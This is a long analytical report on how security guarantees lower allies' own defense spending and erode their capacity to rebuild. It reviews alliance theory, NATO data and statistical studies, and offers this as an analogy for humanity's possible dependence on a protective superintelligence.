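# Alliance dependence and the loss of national self-defense capacity, as a precedent for reliance on a protective superintelligence

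## What it means for a state to depend on a guarantor

Alliance dependence is the condition of a state that could not defend itself if a stronger ally stopped protecting it. Cities lived this way under Athens, provinces under Rome, and much of Europe and East Asia, in part, under the United States since 1945. The weaker country can spend its money on other things, its neighbors have less reason to fear it, and the attack may never come. But its own ability to fight may decline over decades in which it seems unnecessary, and the country may not be able to recover that ability if the protector fails or leaves. In this respect, alliance dependence might serve as a precedent for humanity's reliance on a protective superintelligence, a hypothetical AI far more capable than people that defends humanity against catastrophic threats.

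### Guarantees and abandonment

A guarantor is a stronger state that has promised to defend a weaker one, or that the weaker one expects to defend it. A protected state is any state, province or people whose security depends largely on a guarantor. The definition of a guarantor includes expected help because a government can plan its budget around that help even when no treaty requires it.

In peacetime a guarantor mostly supplies deterrence, which means discouraging an attack before it happens. Mazarr (2021), in *Understanding Deterrence*, distinguishes direct deterrence, which discourages attacks on a state's own territory, from extended deterrence, which discourages attacks on other states. A guarantor practices extended deterrence by threatening to fight for an ally, with nuclear weapons if necessary. This is harder than direct deterrence because the guarantor may have to send forces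 thousands of miles to a place next to the attacker, and the attacker has more reason to doubt that it will. Almost any state will fight for its own territory, but throughout the Cold War people argued over whether the United States would really sacrifice New York for Paris. A threat deters only when the adversary believes that the state making it is able and willing to carry it out, and the American "nuclear umbrella" over allies strains that belief, as pointed out by Defense Priorities (2025), a think tank that favors a more restrained American foreign policy.

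To make their commitments more credible, guarantors station troops where an attack would fall, so that they would have little choice but to respond. But they seldom promise an automatic response. Article 5 of the North Atlantic Treaty, arguably the strongest defense commitment the United States has made, obliges each member to take "such action as it deems necessary". Mazarr traces the wording to a compromise between European governments, which wanted something close to automatic help, and the US Congress, which wanted to keep its war powers. So even the best-protected allies cannot know exactly what help they would get.

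Abandonment is a guarantor's failure to give the help its ally counted on. Snyder (1984), in *The Security Dilemma in Alliance Politics*, uses the word only for breaking a specific alliance obligation, not for simply quitting or changing sides. The broader sense fits dependence better, because a country loses the same protection whether its guarantor withdraws lawfully or breaks its word.

Snyder pairs abandonment with entrapment, in which an ally drags its partner into a war over interests the partner does not share. Reducing one danger can increase the other. Firm support may embolden an ally to act more aggressively, as Peh, Park and Paik (2026) explain, while attempts to restrain it may persuade it to leave. A guarantor can therefore have good-faith reasons for keeping its commitments loose. Rubin (2026) argues that an ally may even justifiably breach its formal duty of defense if it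 reasonably believes that its partner is very likely about to entrap it and it cannot reduce that likelihood.

### Equal allies, dominant allies and protectorates

Security arrangements differ both in how unequal the partners are and in how much authority the weaker one hands over, and these two differences are easy to confuse.

In an alliance between near-equals, each member adds its forces to the other's and would suffer badly if the other failed. Both therefore have a reason to bind the other to firm commitments. Snyder describes the European alliances before 1914 as this kind of mutual dependence. Mattes, in *Reputation, Symmetry, and Alliance Design*, argues that when prospective allies have a history of broken promises, partners of similar power are more likely than unequal ones to accept burdensome safeguards, such as precise terms for when the obligation applies.

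An alliance with one dominant member more closely resembles an exchange of different goods. The political scientist James Morrow, who analyzed 164 alliances formed between 1815 and 1965, called an alliance asymmetric when one ally gains security and the other gains autonomy, by which he meant freedom to pursue the changes it wants in the world. The weaker ally might provide military bases or give the stronger one a say over its policies. Miyaoka's *A Review of the Autonomy-Security Trade-off Model* applies this to Japan, where the treaty of 1960 commits the United States to Japan's defense and lets American forces use bases. Miyaoka also finds Morrow's account too narrow. Japan contributes its own defensive and logistical forces but relies on the United States for strike forces and nuclear deterrence, so a state can depend heavily on its guarantor for one function and much less for another.

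The dominant member of an alliance also has a stake in it. In Snyder's account, NATO's European members depended directly on the United States for their defense, while the United States depended on them only indirectly, because it wanted to contain Soviet power.

The weaker state keeps its formal right to decide in both sorts of alliance, but gives up much of that right in a protectorate. Lake (2003), in *The New Sovereignty in International Relations*, ranks security relationships by how much authority the weaker party has ceded, from none in an alliance to nearly all in an empire, with spheres of influence, protectorates and informal empires in between. In a protectorate, one party cedes control of its foreign affairs to the other. Lake's modern example is the Federated States of Micronesia, an island country in the western Pacific. Its amended compact with the United States, published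 by the U.S. Department of the Interior, gives the United States full authority over Micronesia's defense and obliges it to defend the islanders as it defends its own citizens. The United States may bar any other country's military and, after consultation, block Micronesian actions that it judges incompatible with its defense role. Micronesians may volunteer for the American armed forces. Either government can end the compact on its own.

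### Three layers of defense capacity

A country's ability to defend itself has parts that decay and recover at very different speeds, and it helps to separate three of them.

- Forces in being are the trained troops, weapons and stocks that the state could use now.
- Enabling functions are the intelligence, command, airlift, refuelling, air defense and logistics that let combat units fight together. A country may own good tank battalions and still rely on its guarantor to find the enemy and keep the fuel coming.
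- The ability to produce new forces rests on officers, training schools, an arms industry, and a public willing to serve and to pay.

Atrophy is the loss of the skills, institutions and industry that produce forces, which differs from a cut in the forces themselves. A government that disbands ten battalions keeps the means to rebuild them unless it also loses its training schools, instructors and factories.

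A country can restore its defense budget faster than it can replace experienced officers. Suppose a small country that commissions 200 army officers a year comes under a guarantee, halves its defense budget, and commissions only 40 a year for the next 20 years. Then the guarantee begins to look doubtful, and parliament restores the whole budget in one vote. The country can buy trucks and shells within months if anyone has them to sell. But if a battalion commander needs about 15 years of service, the army has at most 40 candidates from the intake now reaching that seniority, where it once had 200. The first full class of new cadets will need another 15 years to reach it, and their instructors would have to come from the same small group of officers. The government can promote people early, recall retired officers or hire foreigners, and it would probably do all of these, with some loss of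 quality.

Alliances formed between 1815 and 1944 among states other than the United States lasted less than ten years on average, whereas American alliances since the Second World War have averaged more than 40, according to figures that Defense Priorities takes from the political scientist Brian Blankenship. The difference matters because most of an older generation of officers is still serving after eight years of low military spending, but 40 years is longer than most military careers.

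### Four reasons for a small defense budget

Suppose two allies each spend 1 percent of national income on defense. At least four quite different explanations could fit that figure.

Free riding means contributing less to a shared defense because others will supply it. An agreed division of labor can look like free riding from outside. If one ally builds minesweepers and another builds submarines, each saves money by not duplicating the other's fleet. In *Complementarity in alliances*, Gannon (2025) measured this specialization from 1970 to 2014 and found more of it in alliances whose members agreed about threats and had unequal influence over security decisions. Specialization therefore tends to be greatest in alliances with a dominant member, which is also where one would look for free riding.

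A low threat is a third explanation. A country with no likely attacker needs little defense, with or without allies.

The guarantor may also want its ally to stay weak. Blankenship argues in The National Interest's *The U.S. Burden-Sharing Dilemma* that an ally that could defend itself could also go its own way, so a guarantor that values its influence will sometimes accept, or even encourage, a smaller allied army than it could have gotten the ally to build. Lake (2007), in *Escape from the State of Nature*, found that states in hierarchical relationships spend significantly less of their national income on defense than other states do, and interpreted this as a trade of some sovereignty for protection. We can't tell from spending totals alone whether the weaker state is free riding, the stronger state is holding it back, or both.

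Real cases of dependence are usually mixtures. American occupation officials drafted Japan's postwar constitution, which renounces war. Japanese governments then chose light armament and economic growth under American protection, and the sea separated the country from any potential attacker. E-International Relations' *What Do We Know about Alliances and Military Spending?* compares Japan with South Korea in the 1970s. South Korea hosted as many American troops as Japan and had an economy one twenty-fifth the size, yet the United States pressed it far more successfully to build up its own defense. The paper attributes this difference to the hostile army across South Korea's land border and to South Koreans' fear that the Americans would leave.

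A workable test for dependence is to ask what the state would lack if the guarantor's help ended. A free-riding state would lack forces it needs. So would a state under imposed restraint, even though it may have wanted a larger army all along, because the test concerns the state's position, not who is to blame for it. A division of labor counts as dependence to the extent that the partner performs functions the state needs and could not get elsewhere. Between near-equals, that dependence is mutual. A state that spends little because it faces little threat is not dependent, since it would be about as safe alone.

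A country may face little threat because an ocean separates it from its rivals, or because its guarantor is deterring them. In *The Evolution of Deterrence Strategy and Research*, Freedman (2021) observes that deterrence often works so well that people take it for granted, and that at its most successful the would-be aggressor stops considering an attack. A country protected this way could sincerely believe that it has no enemies and learn otherwise only after the guarantor has gone.

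### Rebuild time and warning time

Dependence by itself does no harm so long as the guarantee holds, and it may do little harm afterwards if the state can recover quickly. What matters is a comparison of two periods. Rebuild time is how long a state needs to restore an adequate defense of its own after deciding to do so. Warning time is how long it has between the first clear sign that its guarantor may fail and the moment it must defend itself. Write R for the first and W for the second. Dependence is dangerous when

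R > W

and the difference, R − W, is roughly the period during which the state lies open to attack. If the guarantor of the invented country announces that it will leave in three years, and a hostile neighbor is waiting for that day, the country has three years to do something that, for its senior officers, takes 15.

The inequality is slightly too favorable to governments, because warning time starts at the first clear sign, while rebuild time starts only when the government decides to rebuild. A government that spends two years hoping the sign was false uses up two years of warning without rebuilding anything. If d is that delay, the exposed period becomes R + d − W.

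Both quantities vary by case. What counts as adequate depends on the attacker, on geography and on whether other allies would help, so two countries with identical armies may have different rebuild times. R also depends on which layer of capacity has been lost. Replacing spent ammunition is quicker than training a generation of officers, if someone still makes ammunition. W may be years if the guarantor withdraws by treaty, but it is almost zero if the guarantor stays in the alliance and decides, after fighting starts, that little action is "necessary". By this measure, a country with hardly any army could be safe given enough warning, while one with sizeable forces could be in danger if its guarantor supplied the enabling functions and could withdraw them overnight.

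### The argument in five premises

The case for treating this history as a warning about AI can now be stated in full.

1. A guarantee that a state trusts lowers the state's own defense effort.
2. Low effort, if it lasts long enough, destroys the capacity to produce forces as well as the existing forces and stocks.
3. Rebuilding that capacity takes longer than the warning a failing guarantor gives.
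4. Guarantors do fail or leave.
5. Humanity under a protective superintelligence would be in the same position as a protected state in the respects that matter.

If humanity relied on a protective superintelligence, it would run the same risk as a state that depends on a guarantor. The protection could end when humanity was no longer able to protect itself and had no time to relearn how.

The argument needs all of its premises about states. If trusted guarantees lowered effort but years of low effort left the underlying capacity intact, a threatened state would need only money and a few years to rearm. If capacity did decay but guarantors always gave ample notice, the loss would be expensive but survivable. If guarantors never failed, neither the low effort nor the decay would matter much. The premise about humanity differs because evidence about armies cannot settle it. It requires that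 people would let their own knowledge and skills lapse under such protection (writers on AI call this enfeeblement), that the protector could fail or withdraw, and that recovery would then take longer than the warning allowed. It does not require a superintelligence to resemble a great power in any other way.

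## Why a security guarantee can lower a state's own spending

In the early 1960s NATO's European members were closer to the Soviet army than the United States was, and less able to defend themselves alone. Yet every one of them spent a smaller percentage of its income on defense. Olson and Zeckhauser (1966), in *An Economic Theory of Alliances*, showed that governments could set such budgets simply by pursuing their national interests, though some observers attributed the difference to American moral superiority or to irresponsibility among the allies. Later writers have amended Olson and Zeckhauser's model a good deal, but most still start from it.

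### Defense as a shared good

Economists call something a public good if its suppliers can't practically keep others from enjoying it, or if serving another user costs them little or nothing. Olson and Zeckhauser argued that alliances mainly produce public goods. Once NATO was defending France and West Germany, defending Belgium against a Soviet attack cost it almost nothing more. Excluding Belgium for paying too little would have made little sense, because a Soviet conquest of Belgium would have strengthened the common enemy.

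A government setting its defense budget weighs more defense against the other things it could buy. Defense supplied by its allies has the same effect as a rise in income. A country that grows richer usually wants somewhat more of everything, including security, so it doesn't put the whole gain into security. It cuts its own military budget and spends the savings on other things, while still ending up safer than before.

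A government's reaction curve shows how much it would choose to spend on defense at each level of spending by its ally. The curve normally slopes downward, meaning that the government spends less when its ally spends more. The ally has its own curve, and the alliance is in equilibrium where the two cross, because neither government wants to change its budget given what the other is spending.

Olson and Zeckhauser imagined two allies, Big Atlantis and Little Atlantis, that face the same defense costs, but Big Atlantis wants more defense. If Big Atlantis buys the amount it wants for itself, Little Atlantis already has more defense than it would have bought alone, so its best contribution is zero.

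### A worked example

Olson and Zeckhauser made their case mostly with diagrams, but a simple formula reproduces it. Let a state have income y, which it divides between private goods, c, and its own defense, g. Its ally has defense G, and a share s of that defense also protects this state. Suppose the government wants to make the following sum as large as possible:

U = (1 − a)·ln(c) + a·ln(g + s·G)

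Here a is the weight it gives to defense, and ln is the natural logarithm, which makes each extra unit worth less than the one before. Since c = y − g, moving a small amount of money from private goods to defense costs the state (1 − a)/(y − g) per unit and gains it a/(g + s·G). At the best budget the cost equals the gain:

(1 − a)/(y − g) = a/(g + s·G)

Cross-multiplying gives (1 − a)(g + s·G) = a(y − g), and solving for g gives

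g = a·y − (1 − a)·s·G

If the result is negative, the state spends nothing, since it has no way to sell the surplus protection back to its ally.

The term a·y is what the state would spend alone. The rest is how much of its own defense it cuts because of the ally's help. With a = 0.05, the state cuts 0.95 units of its own defense for each unit of allied defense that protects it, so its total protection rises by only 0.05 units.

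Both allies follow the same rule, and solving their two equations together gives the equilibrium.

| Incomes | Share s | Larger state's defense | Smaller state's defense | Smaller state's defense as % of its income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 and 97 | 0 (no alliance) | 5.00 | 4.85 | 5.0 |
| 100 and 97 | 1 | 4.03 | 1.03 | 1.1 |
| 100 and 50 | 0 (no alliance) | 5.00 | 2.50 | 5.0 |
| 100 and 50 | 1 | 5.00 | 0 | 0 |
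| 100 and 50 | 0.3 | 4.67 | 1.17 | 2.3 |

With incomes of 100 and 97, the richer state spends four times as much on defense as the other, though its income is only 3 percent higher. Because the two states have the same tastes and enjoy the same total protection, they also end up with the same amount of private goods, about 96 each, so the richer state spends all of its extra income on defense. Together they buy about 5.05 units of defense, compared with the 9.85 they would have bought separately.

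When s = 1, an ally with an income of 95 or less contributes nothing. The larger state has 95 left for private goods after paying for its 5 units of defense, and an ally that starts with no more than that has no reason to give any of it up. Both would still gain from more defense if they shared the cost. At incomes of 100 and 50, the larger state values one more unit at exactly what it costs and the smaller state values it at about half that, but neither will pay the full price. Olson and Zeckhauser also conclude that alliances tend to buy too little defense even by their members' own standards.

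### NATO in 1964

Olson and Zeckhauser compared the size of 14 NATO economies in 1964, measured by gross national product (GNP), with the share of GNP that each country spent on defense. These are ten of the 14:

| Country | GNP, billions of dollars | Defense budget, % of GNP |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 569.0 | 9.0 |
| West Germany | 88.9 | 5.5 |
| United Kingdom | 79.5 | 7.0 |
| France | 73.4 | 6.7 |
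| Italy | 43.6 | 4.1 |
| Belgium | 13.4 | 3.7 |
| Denmark | 7.7 | 3.3 |
| Turkey | 6.7 | 5.8 |
| Portugal | 2.9 | 7.7 |
| Luxembourg | 0.5 | 1.7 |

Larger economies tended to spend a larger share of their output on defense, with a rank correlation of 0.49 across the 14 countries. Portugal and Turkey are the clear exceptions. Portugal had the second-smallest economy and the second-highest defense share, but it was fighting an independence movement in Angola, which had nothing to do with NATO. Turkey bordered the Soviet Union, and Olson and Zeckhauser acknowledge that a country on the enemy's border may value defense more than one farther away.

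They also tested the mechanism on NATO's common pipelines and supply depots. Members paid for these by fixed percentages, so a small country that wanted another depot paid only part of its cost. The model implies that small allies should hold back less under that rule. By their figures for 1960, the United States paid 37 percent of these infrastructure costs but accounted for about 74 percent of the members' combined military budgets. Norway paid 2.2 percent of the infrastructure costs and accounted for 0.3 percent of the military budgets. The comparison is suggestive but imperfect, because the host countries, all in continental Europe, also earned foreign exchange from the depots and pipelines and eventually owned them.

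In its purest form, though, the model predicts far too much free riding. West Germany's economy was less than a sixth the size of America's, so with s = 1 the formula gives West Germany, like every other ally, a defense budget of zero. Luxembourg, with an economy under a thousandth the size of America's, would have spent something only if s were below about 0.1 percent. Olson and Zeckhauser suggested that small allies spend more than this partly because a country can get a fair amount of conventional military strength from the first few percent of its income, before the cost of calling up more of its people begins to rise.

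### Forces that protect only their owner

The economist Todd Sandler and several co-authors dropped the assumption that all defense is shared. In their joint-product model, a military budget buys some deterrence that benefits the whole alliance and some protection that benefits only the country paying for it. A nuclear missile force may deter attacks on every ally, while forces that limit damage to one country's territory do little for the others. Plümper and Neumayer's *Free-Riding in Alliances* explains why this distinction mattered more after 1967, when NATO adopted flexible response, a strategy that relied less on immediate nuclear retaliation. When more of the benefit is private, a small ally has to buy more defense for itself. The gap between large and small allies' defense shares should then narrow.

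In the last row of the worked example, where s = 0.3, the smaller state spends 1.17 instead of nothing. That is still less than half of the 2.5 it would spend alone. Its total protection, counting the guarantor's help, is 2.57, so this alliance makes it hardly any safer than it would be alone, and nearly all of its gain is the money it saves.

Portugal's colonial forces are an example of a private benefit, and suspicion between allies can produce another. Olson and Zeckhauser noticed that allies who distrust each other may keep larger armies for use against one another, which also strengthens the alliance. In *External Threat, Internal Rivalry, and Alliance Formation*, Niou and Zeigler (2019) modeled allies who are also rivals. They found that rivalry reduced free riding and that instability within the alliance made weaker allies commit a higher proportion of their resources than stronger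 ones did. A state that fully trusts its guarantor has less reason to keep these extra forces.

### Doubt about the guarantor

Whether a guarantor's forces protect an ally depends on the guarantor's intentions as well as its weapons. *Reconsidering publicness in alliance defence expenditures* (Gates and Terasawa, 2003) concludes that defense spending benefits allies in common if they share interests and are committed to one another, and that otherwise the benefits are private. Plümper and Neumayer think shared interests matter more than the type of weapon. They point out that protective weapons may make a guarantor more willing to fight for its allies, since it would suffer less in return.

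In the formula, doubt about the guarantor has the same effect as a lower s. If a state thinks there is a 30 percent chance that its guarantor will fight for it, it can expect 30 percent of the guarantor's defense on average, so it should spend as it would with s = 0.3. This fits the pattern that Defense Priorities describes, in which allies with more confidence in American help, such as those that host many American troops, are likely to be more tempted to leave the costs to others.

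Averaging probably understates how much a careful government would spend on defense, because all-or-nothing help is riskier than a guaranteed fraction of that help. Suppose the guarantor has 5 units of defense, and a state with an income of 50 thinks the guarantor is 90 percent likely to help. With s = 0.9, the formula gives a budget of zero. If the government instead weighs the two outcomes separately, with the same preferences, it spends about 0.46, or nearly 1 percent of its income. Part of this spending comes from the logarithm, which makes having no defense infinitely bad, and a less extreme assumption would reduce it.

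A guarantor may find it hard to raise its allies' spending by making them doubt its protection. Plümper and Neumayer argue that free riding would end only if the dominant ally could credibly threaten not to defend free riders, and such a threat is hard to believe when the dominant ally's own interests are at stake. Olson and Zeckhauser had similarly argued that the weaker side often has the better bargaining position. The large country values the alliance's forces more, so it would lose more by withholding its own contribution, and even a successful threat would gain it only a small additional contribution from a small ally.

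A guarantor might not want its allies to doubt its commitment, since a potential attacker could come to doubt it too. *Collective Deterrence* (Wolford, Landry and Galambos, 2026) models a coalition led by a great power, facing an adversary that must decide whether to challenge it. When war becomes more worthwhile for the great power, deterrence grows stronger and its partners free ride more. Uncertainty about the great power's costs of war can raise or lower deterrence, depending on how strong its commitment was initially. So a small ally may become safer even as its defense budget falls, for as long as the guarantee lasts.

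### Paying with autonomy

If allies exchange autonomy for security, as Morrow argues, then an ally with a small army may still be giving its protector bases or influence in return. Lanoszka complains in *Do Allies Really Free Ride* that charges of free riding are common although the term's meaning is unclear. One reason for the confusion is that a defense budget can leave out the value of bases.

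A weaker state that trades concessions for a stronger ally's protection has little reason to build up its forces. In Morrow's account, as Miyaoka describes it, changes in the weaker state's military strength barely affect the bargain, because that state contributes concessions and gets its security mainly from the stronger ally. This is partly why Morrow expected unequal alliances to outlast equal ones. The stronger ally may also be content with the weaker state's dependence, since a self-reliant ally can more easily distance itself, as Blankenship (2024) points out.

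Japan fits this account only in part. If arms and concessions were substitutes, Japan should have been able to concede less as it supplied more arms. Miyaoka finds that Japan's military spending has risen since the 1960s, except in the 2000s, and that it took on a widening range of tasks alongside American forces. Yet the area of the American bases hardly changed between the mid-1970s and the mid-2010s. One explanation Miyaoka offers is that the bases benefit Japan too, because the Japanese government sees the troops there as a tripwire that would bring the United States into a war. If so, hosting the bases is not only a concession Japan makes in return for protection.

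Olson and Zeckhauser had already considered allies who offer policy concessions in return for protection. They thought this would make burdens even less equal, because a country that gives up influence over an alliance's policy will value the alliance's forces less and contribute even less to them. Cooperation can also lower defense budgets without free riding. *Free Riding, Network Effects, and Burden Sharing in Defense Cooperation Networks* attributes cooperating countries' lower spending mainly to the fact that they produce security more efficiently.

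### Allies that bargain

The equilibrium in the worked example depends on the assumption that each government takes the other's budget as given and adjusts its own in response, which economists call Cournot behavior. If the guarantor raises its defense spending by 10 percent when s = 0.3, the smaller state cuts its own by about 11 percent.

Palmer (1990), in *Marginal utility, cooperation and free-riding*, questioned whether real allies behave like this. Allies deal with one another repeatedly, so a government that cut its spending every time the United States raised its own could expect trouble from the others. In Palmer's alternative model, allies bargain over their contributions and cooperate to hold the alliance together. Plümper and Neumayer describe the free riding in this model as much milder, with allies spending more when the United States does, though not necessarily in the same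 proportion, and the larger of the small allies responding more than the smallest. Palmer applied both models to NATO and other American alliances and found that most allies spent a smaller share of GNP than the United States but cooperated with it in supplying deterrence. He concluded that "commitment" better describes what these alliances share.

Both models can explain why an ally spends less than its guarantor, but they differ on how allies respond when the guarantor cuts its forces. If governments behave as in the formula, the allies will rebuild their own forces. If they match the guarantor's moves, as in Palmer's model, their budgets could fall too, leaving them weaker just when they have less protection. Statistical tests of how allies respond to American military budgets can help decide between the two.

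### When allied help does not reduce effort

Olson and Zeckhauser made one exception to their rule about unequal burdens. In an all-out war, or at a time of extreme insecurity, a country may want so much more defense than it can afford that it puts the whole value of any allied help into additional security, and so has no reason to cut its own effort. They cite Britain, which maintained and perhaps increased its war effort between 1941 and 1944 while the United States mobilized. The worked example can't reproduce this because it fixes the parameter *a* at 0.05, so a state always puts 95 percent of the value of allied help into private goods.

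The exception narrows the claim that a trusted guarantee lowers effort. The claim is most plausible in long periods of peace, when security seems sufficient and voters would rather spend the money on something else. A loss of military skill is also easiest to overlook in those conditions.

The theory leaves out time. If the guarantee disappears, s falls to zero, and the best defense budget for the state with an income of 50 rises from nothing to 2.5. The result is the same whether the guarantee lasted two years or 40. The model measures defense by spending, so 2.5 units count as the same protection for a country that has lost its instructors and arms factories as for one that never cut its forces. The model can explain why a protected state spends little, but it has no variable for whether that state could recover its capacity.

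## What the data show about allies' spending and willingness to fight

Since about 1960, the United States has accounted for roughly 36 percent of its alliances' combined GDP and more than 61 percent of their defense spending, according to the Cato Institute (2023), a libertarian think tank. It calls the allies' behavior "cheap-riding" because most of them pay something. The figures fit the claim that a trusted guarantee reduces a state's own defense effort, but they might look much the same if the claim were false.

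Plümper and Neumayer explain the difficulty by comparing the United States with Denmark. Denmark's neighbors belong to NATO, and it has no strategic interests beyond the North Atlantic and northwestern Europe. The United States has troops in 150 countries and about 80 percent of the world's aircraft carriers. It would spend a larger share of its income on defense than Denmark even if NATO had never existed. Statisticians call this an identification problem, because the same data fit two explanations and more data of the same kind won't distinguish between them. Ideally we would compare Denmark's budget with what it would have spent without an American guarantee, which nobody can observe.

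The same problem affects Olson and Zeckhauser's correlation of 0.49 for 1964. Todd Sandler and John Forbes later found correlations of 0.32 for 1960 and 0.10 for 1975. They thought free riding had declined because NATO had changed its strategy. Plümper and Neumayer reply that a high correlation can't show free riding, because larger allies also have wider interests to pay for.

### NATO allies and the superpowers' budgets

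Plümper and Neumayer avoided the problem by studying growth in military spending. America's worldwide interests make its military budget large, but they don't require it to grow faster than Denmark's every year. The study estimated two responses for each of 12 smaller NATO allies between 1956 and 1988. The first was how much the ally's spending growth rose with each percentage point of growth in American spending. The second was how much it rose with each point of growth in Soviet spending, in years when Soviet spending grew faster than American spending. The estimates allowed for economic growth, armed conflicts and similarities between neighbors. If the two responses added up to less than 1, Plümper and Neumayer called the ally a free rider.

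| Ally | Response to American growth | Response to Soviet growth | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Portugal | 0.34 | 0.78 | 1.12 |
| West Germany | −0.08 | 0.71 | 0.63 |
| Norway | 0.02 | 0.48 | 0.51 |
| Denmark | −0.06 | 0.43 | 0.37 |
| Italy | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.16 |
| Greece | −0.07 | 0.19 | 0.13 |
| Netherlands | −0.18 | 0.18 | 0.00 |
| Canada | 0.12 | −0.27 | −0.15 |
| Belgium | −0.28 | 0.12 | −0.16 |
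| Turkey | −0.40 | 0.21 | −0.19 |
| France | −0.13 | −0.12 | −0.25 |
| Britain | −0.07 | −0.30 | −0.36 |

Only Portugal passes, but it was a dictatorship for most of the period and fails in its democratic years. West Germany's result is uncertain because it passes in one alternative version of the model. The other ten fail in every version.

The size of an ally's economy had almost no correlation with how much it free rode, but location had a stronger one. With Portugal left out, allies that bordered a Warsaw Pact country, or lay within 150 miles of one by sea, tended to free ride less (a correlation of −0.72). This result covers 11 countries, and Turkey, which bordered the Soviet Union, doesn't fit it well.

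Britain's place at the bottom is a reason not to take the ranking too literally. Britain had nuclear weapons and paid for more of NATO's defense than any other ally except the United States, but it was also giving up an empire. As Plümper and Neumayer acknowledge, a country that trims a large budget scores worse on this test than one that lets a small budget grow. A more serious limitation for this report is that they didn't run the test on a neutral country such as Sweden for comparison, so we can't tell whether states without a guarantee would have kept up with the superpowers any better.

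The estimates do help us choose between Palmer's bargaining model and the simpler one in which an ally cuts its budget whenever its guarantor spends more. Palmer's own estimates for NATO favored the bargaining model, since allies raised their defense shares when the United States raised its own, though by less. Plümper and Neumayer's growth figures are mixed. Turkey, Belgium, the Netherlands and France clearly moved in the opposite direction to the United States. Portugal and Canada clearly moved with it, and the other six allies barely responded. Neither model describes all the allies, and these small yearly changes are limited evidence of how allies would respond if the guarantor left.

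### Small members of 204 alliances

NATO is only one alliance, and an unusual one. Alley (2021), in *Reassessing the Public Goods Theory of Alliances*, studied 204 alliances formed between 1919 and 2007 and compared changes in military spending between members with larger and smaller shares of their alliance's GDP. The study found little evidence that the smaller members free rode. The Statecraft Lab (2021), a research group Alley belonged to, suggests this may be because alliance security is less of a public good than the theory assumes, or because allies bargain over what each contributes.

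So two quite different research designs fail to support Olson and Zeckhauser's prediction that the smallest allies free ride most. Guarantees could still lower effort, though. If an American guarantee reduced every ally's spending by the same percentage, comparing large allies with small ones wouldn't show the reduction.

### Guarantees that states have reason to trust

Pooling all alliances may also hide an effect that only credible ones have. In *Arms versus Democratic Allies*, DiGiuseppe and Poast (2016) analyzed 5,889 yearly observations of countries from 1950 to 2001. When they treated all defense pacts alike, having one made no detectable difference to military spending. They then separated democratic allies from the rest, because they expected democratic leaders to find it harder to break a treaty once a legislature had ratified it. A country with a democratic ally spent about 5 percent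 less within the year. Countries with non-democratic allies spent slightly more, but the Warsaw Pact probably explains part of this, since the difference was no longer statistically significant after controlling for membership in it.

A simpler comparison gives a similar result. In the five years after forming an alliance with a democracy, 53 percent of states reduced their military spending as a share of GDP. The figure was 35 percent for states that allied with a non-democracy and 34 percent for those that formed no alliance.

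The 5 percent grows with time because each year's budget starts from the last one. Let β be the immediate effect on the logarithm of spending and γ the fraction of last year's level that carries over. After n years the effect is

β(1 − γⁿ)/(1 − γ)

With DiGiuseppe and Poast's estimates of β = −0.0525 and γ = 0.903, the result after 20 years is about −0.47, which means spending roughly 38 percent lower. Their own simulation puts spending 39 percent below that of a state with no alliance. Nobody observed a fall of that size directly, and the figure depends heavily on the model's estimate of budget inertia. Another version of their model gives each country its own baseline, which removes permanent differences such as geography. Its estimates (β = −0.0472, γ = 0.770) imply a reduction of only about 18 percent after 20 years, which is probably the safer figure.

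The result less clearly applies to NATO. To check that NATO wasn't driving their findings, DiGiuseppe and Poast added a separate term for membership. Having a democratic ally was still associated with about 5 percent less military spending, but NATO membership was associated with about 7 percent more, which more than cancels it. NATO may have pressed its members to build forces, or the countries that joined may have spent more because they worried about the Soviet army. The link between democratic allies and lower spending may also partly reflect reverse causation, since countries that spend little seem more likely to have democratic allies. When DiGiuseppe and Poast modeled both directions together, the negative effect on spending remained.

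Democracy is only a rough guide to reliability, and it can't explain why confidence in the same democratic guarantor rises and falls. Alley's second study, the subject of Statecraft Lab's *Alliance Participation, Treaty Depth, and Military Spending* (2021), measured the depth of alliance treaties. A deep treaty commits its members to extensive defense cooperation, while members of a shallow one promise help and little else. Junior members of deep alliances usually cut their military spending, while junior members of shallow ones often raised it after joining. Alley's explanation is that deep treaties are more credible.

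The increase under shallow treaties is harder to explain with the theory of shared defense, in which even doubtful help should save an ally some money. Alley and Blankenship, writing for E-International Relations, argue that a partner can get an ally to spend more by playing on its fear of abandonment. This works better when the treaty is shallow (has few provisions for mutual support), when the partner is short of money or under domestic pressure to reduce its commitments, and when the ally faces a serious threat.

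### Lower spending through cooperation

Signing more bilateral defense agreements tended to raise a country's defense spending between 1990 and 2010, according to Brandon Kinne and Stephanie Kang's *Free Riding, Network Effects, and Burden Sharing in Defense Cooperation Networks*. The agreements covered matters such as training, joint exercises, arms trade and intelligence. Each additional agreement raised the odds of a one-step increase in spending, on an 11-step scale, by about 9 percent. Kinne and Kang's explanation is that either partner can punish the other for contributing too little by withholding its own cooperation. When allies do spend less, one reason might be that cooperation makes defense cheaper.

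The effect weakened when a country's partners also had agreements with one another. Each such triangle of countries lowered the odds of an increase by about 2 percent, and the number of possible triangles grows quickly as a country adds agreements. For a country with 25 agreements and no triangles, the odds of an increase were about eight times those of a country with no agreements, but that difference disappeared if 15 percent of the possible triangles existed.

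Kinne and Kang tested for free riding by checking whether triangles reduced a country's spending more when its partners spent more. They found no sign of this, so they attribute the lower spending to efficiency, since countries in dense networks can align their policies and equipment. These agreements contain no promise to fight, so the study doesn't directly test the effect of a guarantee, but it does show that a falling defense budget may reflect better value for money.

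### Foreign troops and willingness to fight

If trust in a guarantor lowers effort, the effect should be strongest where the guarantor has stationed troops. *Tripwires and free-riders*, by Jakobsen and Jakobsen, reviews how such deployments affect the host's own military effort. Carla Martinez Machain and Clifton Morgan found that American deployments somewhat reduced the number of troops the host itself maintained. Michael Allen and colleagues found that hosts outside NATO spent less on defense when they had more American troops, while hosts inside NATO spent more. This is the second set of results in which NATO is an exception.

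The World Values Survey, which has interviewed people in about 100 countries, asks whether they would be willing to fight for their country if war came. Jakobsen and Jakobsen compared the answers from 1981 to 2014 with the number of American troops in each country. In countries with fewer than 100 American troops, an average of 75.1 percent said yes. In countries with more than 1,000, the average was 56.8 percent.

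Germany and Japan account for part of that 18-point gap. Both hosted more than 30,000 American troops throughout the period, and both have reasons from the Second World War to distrust military force. In Japan, the share willing to fight ranged from 20 to 33 percent. Without these two countries, the averages for the groups with more American troops rise by 5 to 7 points, and the gap shrinks to roughly 12. But it isn't clear that they should be excluded, because some scholars attribute their pacifism to defeat, and others to the American troops who made large armies of their own unnecessary.

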